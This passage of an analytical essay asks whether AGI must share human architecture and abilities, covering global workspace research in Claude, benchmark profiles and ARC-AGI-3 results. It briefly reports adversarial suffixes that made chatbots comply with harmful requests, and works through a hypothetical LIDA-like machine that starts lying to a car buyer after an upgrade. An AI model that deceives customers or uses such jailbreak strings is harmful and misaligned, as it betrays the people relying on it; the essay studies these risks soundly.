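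Yudkowsky advised against claiming that all minds, or no minds, do a given thing. His argument therefore supports the claim that an AGI need not be humanlike, but not that it won't be.

### What evolution had to work with

A stronger argument is that evolution and engineers work under different conditions. Evolution built the brain from slow parts. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper puts neurons at 200 cycles a second, so someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row. The brain therefore has to do an enormous amount of work in parallel. It also has to fit inside a skull and run on roughly 20 watts. Engineers can use two-gigahertz processors, which run ten million times as many cycles a second as a neuron, and data centres that draw as much power as a town.

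Evolution also lacks foresight, so it can build a complex organ only if each stage is useful at the time. Yudkowsky gives the example of five imaginary genes for the parts of an eye, each carried independently by a fifth of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 would inherit all five. New parts therefore have to spread one at a time, each building on parts that nearly everyone already has. A human designer can foresee that five parts will work together and add them all at once.

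Human abstract thought relies heavily on brain systems for sight and hearing, and Yudkowsky thinks one reason may be that those systems already existed when abstract thought evolved. An engineer might have built a separate system for abstract thought.

He also warned against reading too much into this. Early AI researchers assumed that general intelligence didn't need senses, left them out, and failed. He admitted that this proves little by itself, since those programs also lacked other human features, such as legs. The brain area that recognises faces is a subtler example. It looks like a human peculiarity that a machine could do without, but some evidence from brain damage suggests that people also use it to acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so an engineer who left it out might lose a general ability.

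The engineer Eric Drexler draws the contrast more broadly. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, sets evolved and engineered systems side by side:

| | Evolved | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Separate organisms | Systems of components |
| Source of new copies | Birth and development | Downloading files |
| Basis for learning | Individual experience | Pooled training data |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and imitation | Copying the model |
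| Skills required | Getting by in life generally | Performing specific tasks |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for purpose |
| Self-modification, continuous existence, acting in the wider world | Necessary | Optional |

Today's language models match the engineered column in most rows of the table. Developers train one model on text from millions of people and run many copies of it at once, and each copy can stop when its task is done.

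The comparison is weaker for internal design. Developers had fast processors that could carry out long sequences of steps, yet they made the most progress with networks that do vast numbers of simple operations in parallel, as brains do. Training a language model also works partly as evolution does, through small corrections that each have to help more or less at once, although one correction can adjust billions of numbers together, which evolution can't do. The hardware is free of evolution's constraints, but similar ones still shape what it learns.

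### General capability without a single mind

Drexler thinks most writers on AI risk still model AI on humans. They remove human emotions and values but keep an agent that has goals and makes decisions, a model he traces to idealised accounts of human decision-making. He says this puts intelligence in "an inherently mind-shaped slot". Others see human minds as a small cluster among possible minds, but he thinks minds of any kind are a small cluster among possible intelligent systems.

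He asks the reader to imagine a coordinated pool of AI services that together do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss tasks in ordinary language, design cars and spacecraft, and automate the development of better AI. People would be inclined to call the pool a general, high-level AI, even though no single component needs to do all this and the pool as a whole needn't have any goal of its own. The pool could include services that compete to do the same task, or one that proposes plans and another that criticises them. A client could consult either, which isn't possible with the parts of one agent.

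Drexler's proposal goes further than a different design for a mind, and it conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that no set of specialised programs could amount to general intelligence. Drexler answers that one of the services in the pool is developing new services, so the pool can extend itself to tasks it couldn't do before. Nobody has built a complete pool like this. Meanwhile, language models have combined translation, conversation, programming and much else in one network, which is less modular than what he describes.

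Drexler shows that an AGI could work differently from a human mind, but he does not predict that it will. He accepts that others have argued persuasively that designers may move towards mind-like systems, on purpose or by accident, and he leaves open how strong that tendency is. He also considers it plausible that general learning ability requires humanlike learning from humanlike experience, because humans are the only known example of general learners.

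### Is the brain a general learner?

The difference between an engineered mind and a human one also depends on how the human mind works. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper builds on the work of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a large collection of evolved programs, each for a problem our ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate or noticing a predator. An AI developer would have little reason to reproduce those programs.

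Jacob Cannell argues nearly the opposite in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He thinks the genome supplies a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits, and that people learn all their other significant mental skills. His best evidence comes from rewired brains. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported redirecting signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed features typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues found that blind people who navigate by echoes process the returning clicks largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

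If Cannell is right, brains and artificial neural networks already share a basic plan, in which a fairly uniform network learns its abilities from experience. He called this plan a path to AGI, perhaps the only viable one. Later progress has favoured him over Yudkowsky, who blamed AI's failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence and recommended a design with many specialised subsystems. Large language models, for example, stack copies of one kind of layer and learn mostly by predicting text.

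Still, many designs count as general learners. Cannell reports that a wide variety of learning algorithms reproduce features of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, which suggests the likeness comes more from the data than from the algorithm. A machine that learned from very different data might therefore develop unfamiliar features.

### Convergence in designs and representations

Some researchers trying to build whole minds have also arrived at similar designs. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", which its supporters now call the common model of cognition. It has modules for perception and movement, a working memory, a long-term memory for facts and another for skills. It runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds and selects one action in each. They drew the model from several existing architectures, including ACT-R,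 which was developed to explain human psychology, and Soar, whose developers were more interested in building capable AI. Agreement between projects with different aims is some evidence for a common solution. But these researchers read each other's work, borrowed from the same psychology and offered the model as an account of humanlike minds, so we can infer little from it about other kinds of minds.

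In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that trained networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured what share of each item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the other. More capable language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether that meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

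Later evidence on whether networks converge is mixed. Rishi Jha and colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that they could translate one text model's internal representations into another's without matched examples, which would be hard if the two had little in common. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that commonly used similarity scores rise with network size even where there is no real similarity. After correcting for this, they still found that different networks place the same items close together, but most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared.

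Even complete agreement would not mean a shared architecture. Two navigation programs can store the same map and plan routes in different ways.

### A global workspace inside language models

The evidence that bears most directly on architecture comes from global workspace theory, a theory about people that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. It describes the brain as a set of specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, that work fast, in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. People can describe what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the examples of an image that pops into someone's head and a plan for where to go shopping. People are not aware of the work done by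 the circuits that adjust their posture.

With Jean-Pierre Changeux, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a version that describes how neurons could do this. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two of its signatures. The first is "ignition", in which activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus either surges across much of the brain and sustains itself or quickly dies away. The second is limited capacity, which explains why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Other scientists explain conscious access differently.

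Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in the Claude models made by Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that list until the last layer yields a prediction of what comes next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which patterns in the middle layers the model was ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ they calculated

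J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

- h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t in the text.
- h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one.
- The fraction measures how much each final number changes when one of the earlier numbers changes slightly.
- The average covers many positions in 1,000 pieces of text.

Combining J_ℓ with the model's own output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging across contexts mostly removes patterns that happen to produce a word in one context and keeps those that tend to produce it in many. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that can be built from a small number of these word directions "J-space". J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

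Patterns found by a method built around output words should predict what a model says, but surprisingly they also carried reasoning that the model never put into words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's J-space contained "spider", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

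Other tasks bypassed the J-space. While the model processed a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space patterns, the model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions and judgements of sentiment, but its performance collapsed on questions that needed several steps of unstated reasoning. This resembles the split in people between deliberate thought and routine processing.

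The same kind of swap was less reliable when Gurnee and colleagues tried it across many questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. It succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. It worked poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the method misses how the model represents them.

### Is this likeness of architecture?

In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines a mind's architecture as whatever stays fixed while its memories change. By that standard, a trained model's resemblance to the brain is partly architectural as well as behavioural, though it is far from complete. The model's connections stay fixed while it is in use, and in the middle layers they amplify J-space patterns at the next processing step roughly ten times as strongly as random ones. Some of the components that carry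 information from one word to later words specialise in passing on J-space patterns. When researchers switched off the top 1 per cent of these components, the model reported a concept they had planted in its activity 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Switching off random components in the same layers had no such effect.

| | The brain, according to the theory | Claude, according to the study |
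|---|---|---|
| Processors | Specialised and largely separate | No obvious separation |
| Carriers of the broadcast | Neurons with long-range connections | Patterns in units that also do other work |
| Route of the broadcast | Loops that feed activity back | Forwards through the layers and on to later words |
| Entry | Competitive, with sudden ignition | A sharp switch between two readings of an ambiguous word; competition only partly shown |
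| Capacity | Three or four items in most estimates | About six unrelated words, with one or two in any single layer |

Gurnee and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the full architecture. The missing feedback loops may matter less than they seem to. Dehaene and Naccache note that a series of layers can partly substitute for a loop, and that a model reads its own output as it writes. They also list features of a human mind that the model lacks altogether, including a body and a lasting memory of its past conversations.

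Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thought, which both brains and machines develop because they need it. Nobody designed Claude to have a workspace, and training didn't directly reward one, which is some evidence for this view. Dehaene and Naccache know the theory better than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in the result. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited their comments, and their model inspired much of the work. Anthropic's researchers were also looking for a workspace, so they might have missed an equally important structure with no human counterpart.

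Claude also learned from human writing, so it may have picked up this organisation from people instead of arriving at it independently. Finding a workspace in a capable network never trained on human language would be much better evidence of convergence.

### "Need not" and "will not"

Whether an AGI needs a human architecture depends on how finely one describes the architecture. Language models already do a wide range of intellectual work without copying the brain at the level of neurons, feedback loops and separate processors. If the best of them have general intelligence, as Chen and colleagues argue, they are working examples of AGI with an unhuman design. Otherwise, we can only infer whether an AGI needs those features, and the arguments for convergence give no reason to think that the abilities language models lack depend on them.

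The claim that an AGI need not work like a human mind is less certain for broad features of cognition. Any mind with limited resources may need to learn from experience and share a small part of its information widely among its own processes. If so, every AGI would resemble a human mind in these ways, as every aeroplane resembles a bird in having wings.

Predicting that an AGI will not work like a human mind requires evidence about what developers are likely to build and what training is likely to produce. Easy copying and pooled data favor designs unlike the human mind, while human training data and the example of the brain favor similar ones. If the workspace study holds up, it shows one humanlike feature appearing without developers aiming for it. A confident forecast that AGI will have nothing important in common with a human mind therefore has little support.

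But we can infer very little about a system's goals from its having a shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found one in a Claude model that had been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant. Training it as an assistant kept the workspace but changed its contents to reflect the assistant's point of view. For example, concern about a user's safety began to appear there while the model was still reading the user's message. The same broad organisation could therefore serve both a text predictor and an assistant. Drexler similarly argues that a machine can learn to do human tasks through curiosity, imagination and imitation without acquiring a human's goals in life.

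## Do the abilities of real AI systems differ from ours?

Test results can count for or against the premise about abilities. Writers on AI call a system's abilities "jagged" when it far outdoes people at some tasks and does badly at others that people find easy. For example, a language model may correctly state more facts than any individual could, yet make mistakes about where an object is once it has gone out of sight.

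Human abilities are uneven too. Most adults recognise hundreds of faces at a glance but struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. We don't call this unevenness jagged, because we judge what is easy by our own performance. To show that AI abilities are jagged, we therefore have to compare them with human abilities, not just list high and low scores.

### Profiles of six systems

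The most detailed recent profiles come from Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They wanted to help employers decide which tasks to give to AI. An employer can't tell from a score of 85 per cent on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, which tasks the system will get wrong. Similarly, knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85 per cent of her attempts is little use unless we also know how high the bars were. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict she will fail at three.

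To find the height of each bar, Prunty and colleagues took 18 abilities from psychology, such as working memory and spatial reasoning, and wrote a scale for each from 0 (not needed) to 5 (needed at a very high level). Two language models then used the scales to rate about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities because their ratings disagreed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that needed one ability in a group usually needed the others.

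A statistical model then worked backwards from each system's right and wrong answers to its level on each group of abilities:

m_k = c_k − d_k

z = α − log(average of e^(−m_k))

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

- c_k is the system's level on ability k, and d_k is the level the question demands.
- m_k is the margin between them.
- The average covers only the abilities that the question needs.
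- α is a constant, the same for every system.

Suppose that α is 0 and a question needs two abilities, on which a system has margins of +2 and −2. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, the system's chance of success would be 50 per cent. If only the weaker ability mattered, it would be 12 per cent. The formula gives 21 per cent, so a strength makes up for part of a weakness. Prunty and colleagues chose this rule because it recovered the known profiles of simulated systems well, but that doesn't show that real tasks combine abilities this way.

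The study profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini).

| Group of abilities | Average estimated level | Right answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
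| Episodic memory (of particular events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (keeping track of unseen things) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

All six systems had similar profiles, strong on knowledge, language and social understanding and weak on planning and reasoning about objects. The better systems stood out mainly in planning and control. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on action planning, while the next best system scored 2.37.

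For the workplace half of the study, 410 employees in six fields chose their five most important activities. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the abilities a "robot helper" would need. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do things) ranked highest for almost every activity. As a result, the ranking of the systems hardly changed across activities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18. Social activities were a partial exception. For example, GPT-4o mini led the four weaker systems at building rapport. The scores rank the systems but do not estimate how likely any of them is to do a task well.

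The study shows a shared, uneven profile, but it is weaker evidence that this profile differs from a human one, because Prunty and colleagues did not test any people. They also warn that a level of 4 on one scale is not equivalent to a 4 on another, so the gap between 5.59 and 0.29 has no obvious human counterpart. The raw results vary much less, from 46 to 65 per cent, so the large differences in estimated level depend heavily on the statistical model. That model was worst at separating the three weakest groups from the other abilities. Most of the questions were also in text, which tests planning and perception poorly.

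### Puzzle games and research mathematics

A test called ARC-AGI-3 allows a more direct comparison with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, launched it in March 2026. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people given no instructions solved all 135 games, while no leading model scored even 1 per cent. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the best launch score as 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Yet models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad the previous summer.

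The scoring makes the gap look larger than it was. For each level of a game, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it scores 1 per cent, even though it finished the level. The baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people wouldn't get full marks either. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but a model at 0.5 per cent was still far below the average person.

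Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers the July results, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the September results. The newest scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site, so they still need to be confirmed against ARC Prize's own published results.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Source |
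|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | Buntz |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

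The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests. The standard harness gives every model the same simple set-up and keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

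The other test, FrontierMath, comes from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written by mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A few weeks later, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, by the blogger thezvi's count in *AI #189*.

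In September 2026 a single model, Astra, could solve nearly all of a set of mathematics problems that would defeat almost everyone, yet it scored 62.7 per cent at games that members of the public can play. The two scores are not directly comparable, because FrontierMath counts right answers and ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency against a good human player. Astra was far ahead of the average person in mathematics. It was also modestly ahead in the games, if OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent also roughly holds for those used in the official scoring.

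### Reliability and kinds of error

Two workers with the same average score can differ in how often they fail and in what kinds of mistake they make.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls to a given level. In 2025 it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about an hour, and 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take them about 15 minutes. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so this gap doesn't by itself show that the model's reliability differs from ours. To show that, METR would need to measure how people's success rates fall as tasks get longer.

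Prunty and colleagues think predictability matters more than the failure rate. They argue that a weaker system is easier to use than a stronger one if its failures follow from known features of the task, because an employer can plan around them. We make such predictions about people all the time. For example, we expect an accountant who can untangle a company's tax affairs to be able to read a bus timetable. This kind of inference can fail with a jagged system.

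The best-known unhuman errors come from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a system go wrong. A few changes to the pixels of a dog photograph, too small for people to notice, can make an image classifier label it a cat. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered a set of training images in this way, gave each one the wrong label that the alteration suggested, and trained a new classifier on them. The labels looked like nonsense to people, but in one version with ten categories, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, the new classifier labelled 63 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. The tiny changes therefore contained patterns that help identify what a picture shows, though people don't notice them.

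Later work found that altered images also affect human vision, though only faintly. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered images and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. They picked the image altered towards "cat" more often than chance. In the same year, however, Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding certain strings of near-gibberish to the end of harmful requests made several chatbots comply, which is hard to imagine working on a person.

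A system can also differ from people by making too few mistakes. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that a humanlike system should reproduce people's successes, mistakes, doubts and disagreements. They gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and social reasoning. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. One benchmark classifies the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. On this question, a model that gave the official answer would be less humanlike than one that was marked wrong.

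### Are the gaps closing?

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, so one of the widest known gaps between AI and human performance narrowed substantially in six months. Not all of the rise reflects better general reasoning.

Some of the difference comes from test settings. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with two settings that preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings like these but rules out software built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

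Some of Claude Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 may come from practice. Its developers had seen the benchmark's format by the time they finished the model, so they could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. But in another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, told The Decoder that this pattern is consistent with training on that genre of puzzle, though his test can't show what Anthropic did.

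Still, there is good evidence of progress. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI. AI is also improving at physical tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's results on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent and its predecessor 27.6. Astra scored only 29.8 per cent on that test, although it was less than five points behind Fable 5.2 on a coding test. Even the leading models therefore have different strengths and weaknesses.

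An AI system can catch up with people on every ability without its profile becoming humanlike. The system in our example scored 100, 95 and 20, where a person scored 50 on each ability. If its scores tripled to 300, 285 and 60, it would beat the person at everything, but its best score would still be five times its worst. Its profile would become humanlike only if the weak ability caught up with the strong ones.

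The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected AI's abilities to be uneven compared with ours, for much the same reason as J. Storrs Hall. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he reasoned that by the time a machine matched people in every respect, it would be far ahead in many. He proposed calling such a machine "human-capable" instead of "human-level".

The results so far fit his expectation better than they fit convergence on a human profile. AI systems advanced in mathematics while they were still behind at the games. High scores can hide this unevenness, because a test with a maximum of 100 per cent cannot measure ability beyond that. A model that scores 98 per cent on FrontierMath and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 looks equally good at both, although its lead over people is far larger on one than on the other.

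Some gaps also remain. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and hallucinations (made-up facts) no longer explain why, so the gaps are harder to describe. This is one experienced user's judgement, but if he is right, the failures that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted on obvious-looking tasks may be getting rarer, even though the wider prediction of uneven abilities still holds.

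### Why abilities are a poor guide to architecture

Machines with such different abilities need not have very different architectures, because what a system can do also depends on what it has learned. Two people with the same kind of brain can't do each other's crosswords if one speaks only Finnish and the other only Japanese. A language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it has never handled a physical object. Almost any learner with that history would probably know a lot of facts and be poor at reasoning about objects.

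In 2023, Goertzel listed weaknesses of language models, including very limited theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and feel) and limited complex reasoning, and traced many of them to the models' architecture. Three years later, social cognition was among the strongest abilities in the profiles by Prunty and colleagues, and models were solving research mathematics. As far as outsiders can tell, the best models still use the same broad type of neural network, so more and better training seems to have fixed much of what looked like design flaws. Prunty and colleagues caution that a model may pass theory-of-mind tests by matching them to similar ones in its training data.

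Tools also affect what a system can do. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Prunty and colleagues tested models without such help. They point out that software to track what is happening out of view would in effect give a model object permanence. People rely on tools in the same way. Someone who can't multiply two three-digit numbers mentally can usually do it on paper, with no change to the brain.

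The inference is just as unreliable in the other direction, because different methods can produce the same results. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people depend heavily on planning and procedural memory, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns.

Of the differences in ability, memory points most clearly to a difference in architecture. A person who plays a new game remembers it afterwards without help. A language model's connections stay fixed while it plays, so it can use earlier discoveries only if the harness passes them back to it. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent in the standard harness and 96.7 per cent with the provider adapter. Much of its trouble with the games therefore seems to have been in remembering what it had found out, and ordinary software could largely make up for that without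 changing the model.

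## How could a humanlike architecture make goals harder to specify?

Billy Brown complained in 1998 that people choose their goals in several different ways and obey their own prohibitions only some of the time. Hanson reasonably replied that there was no obvious reason to avoid the human way. Giving a reason requires explaining how a feature of human minds would make goals harder for a designer to specify. The literature on AI safety suggests several explanations. Each combines a claim about people, which psychologists and neuroscientists can test, with a claim about machines, which still rests mostly on argument.

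### Goals with no single location

Goals could be harder to specify in an AI built like an animal brain, because animal brains don't seem to keep each goal in one place where an engineer could find and edit it. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by using a drug to make them ill after eating some. Rats that had earned only 100 pellets now pressed the lever much less, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before, out of habit, even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

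In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) describes a similar division in the mathematics of learning. One method assigns a value directly to an action, based on past experience. The other uses a model of cause and effect to predict the action's outcome, and values the action by that outcome. Cushman uses this distinction to explain human morality because the usual contrast between emotion and reason has shortcomings that even its leading supporters admit. For example, someone may dislike both the act of lying and its consequences. These two judgments usually agree, but they can conflict when a lie would comfort a dying relative.

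If engineers copied this arrangement, they might correct a machine's idea of a good outcome without changing its habits. Experiments provide good evidence that animals and people have this division between habits and ideas of good outcomes, but the difficulty for engineers is an inference from that evidence.

LIDA, a computer model of human cognition developed by Stan Franklin and his team, builds on Baars's global workspace theory, in which specialised processes compete to broadcast information to all the others. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe how LIDA might work through a moral problem. They note that nobody had yet built a machine capable of sophisticated moral decisions.

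Suppose a LIDA-like machine is selling a used car that was once in a crash, and a customer asks whether it has ever been in one. Small programs called codelets each search the incoming information for one kind of feature. One codelet detects that a sale is close and joins a coalition that supports saying no. Another detects that the customer is relying on the answer and joins a coalition that supports telling the truth. The stronger coalition wins access to the workspace, which broadcasts that coalition's message to the processes for memory, learning and choosing an action. The machine then acts and begins a new cycle. LIDA runs five to ten cycles a second.

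The competition is essential to LIDA's design. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) contrasts it with an ordinary message system, which just carries information from one component to another. In LIDA, space is limited, so some messages cannot get through.

Wallach and colleagues hold that moral judgement depends on more than one or two dedicated mechanisms. Habits, feelings and attitudes also carry values, and moral choices use much of the same machinery as other choices. An engineer therefore couldn't find such a machine's commitment to honesty in any single component.

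Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that good behaviour in a LIDA-like machine depends on the right coalitions of moral codelets winning each time. Suppose the machine runs five cycles a second, one cycle in 100 involves a moral matter, and the right coalition wins 99.9 per cent of those contests. An eight-hour day would include 1,440 such contests. If they are independent, the chance that the right coalition wins them all is only about 24 per cent.

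However, a moral concern can lose one contest without the machine acting badly. Complex decisions take many cycles in LIDA, so the concern may win a later contest before the machine has finished its answer. Wallach and colleagues also expect that machines will eventually need explicit principles to check the choices that emerge from bottom-up processes. They concede that a LIDA-based agent may still fall short of ethical ideals. Their practical aim is for it to consider as many morally relevant facts as possible in the time available.

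Many people with minds of this general kind also keep stable commitments, such as staying sober for decades or refusing bribes throughout a career. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture based on the dual-process theory of moral decision-making* calls human moral decisions "often remarkably robust" and attributes this partly to people's use of both moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning. Its proposed model learns how much weight to give each, and a large online experiment on moral learning confirmed the model's predictions.

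Having several systems can therefore make a mind more reliable, depending on how it combines them. If any system can veto an action, a bad action gets through only when all of them fail, whereas if the strongest system always wins, one failure may be enough to let a bad action through.

### An upgrade that changes a choice

People keep their commitments while their brains change slowly, but engineers might upgrade a machine every few months. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry most about drastic changes to a LIDA-like system, after which they think it could be very difficult or even impossible to ensure that the right coalitions still win.

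A simplified version of the car-selling machine shows how an upgrade could change a choice. One module scores each possible answer for how well it serves the task, and another scores how moral it is. The machine gives the answer with the higher total:

total = ½ × task score + ½ × moral score

The engineers then improve the task module, and its signals become twice as strong.

| Answer | Moral score | Task score before | Total before | Task score after | Total after |
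|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Deceit | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 18 | 10 |

The machine used to tell the truth, but now it lies. Its moral module is unchanged and still scores honesty at 10 and deceit at 2, so an engineer who tested only that module would find nothing wrong.

A smaller upgrade might have given a false sense of security. If task scores are multiplied by *g*, the total for honesty is 2*g* + 5 and the total for deceit is 4.5*g* + 1. Deceit scores higher once *g* is above 1.6. After a 50 per cent increase in task scores, the machine would still be honest, by 8 to 7.75, but a further 10 per cent increase, to *g* = 1.65, would make it deceitful.

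The fault is that the architecture couples capability and motivation. The strength of the task module's signals indicates how well each answer would work, but it also determines how much weight the task gets against morality. By strengthening the signals, the engineers increased the machine's motivation to sell cars.

A humanlike design makes this coupling likely because its processes compete for influence, and anything that strengthens a process can help it win. In LIDA, learning could make this worse because successful results reinforce the behaviour that led to them. For example, if the lie sells the car, deceit may have an advantage the next time processes compete.

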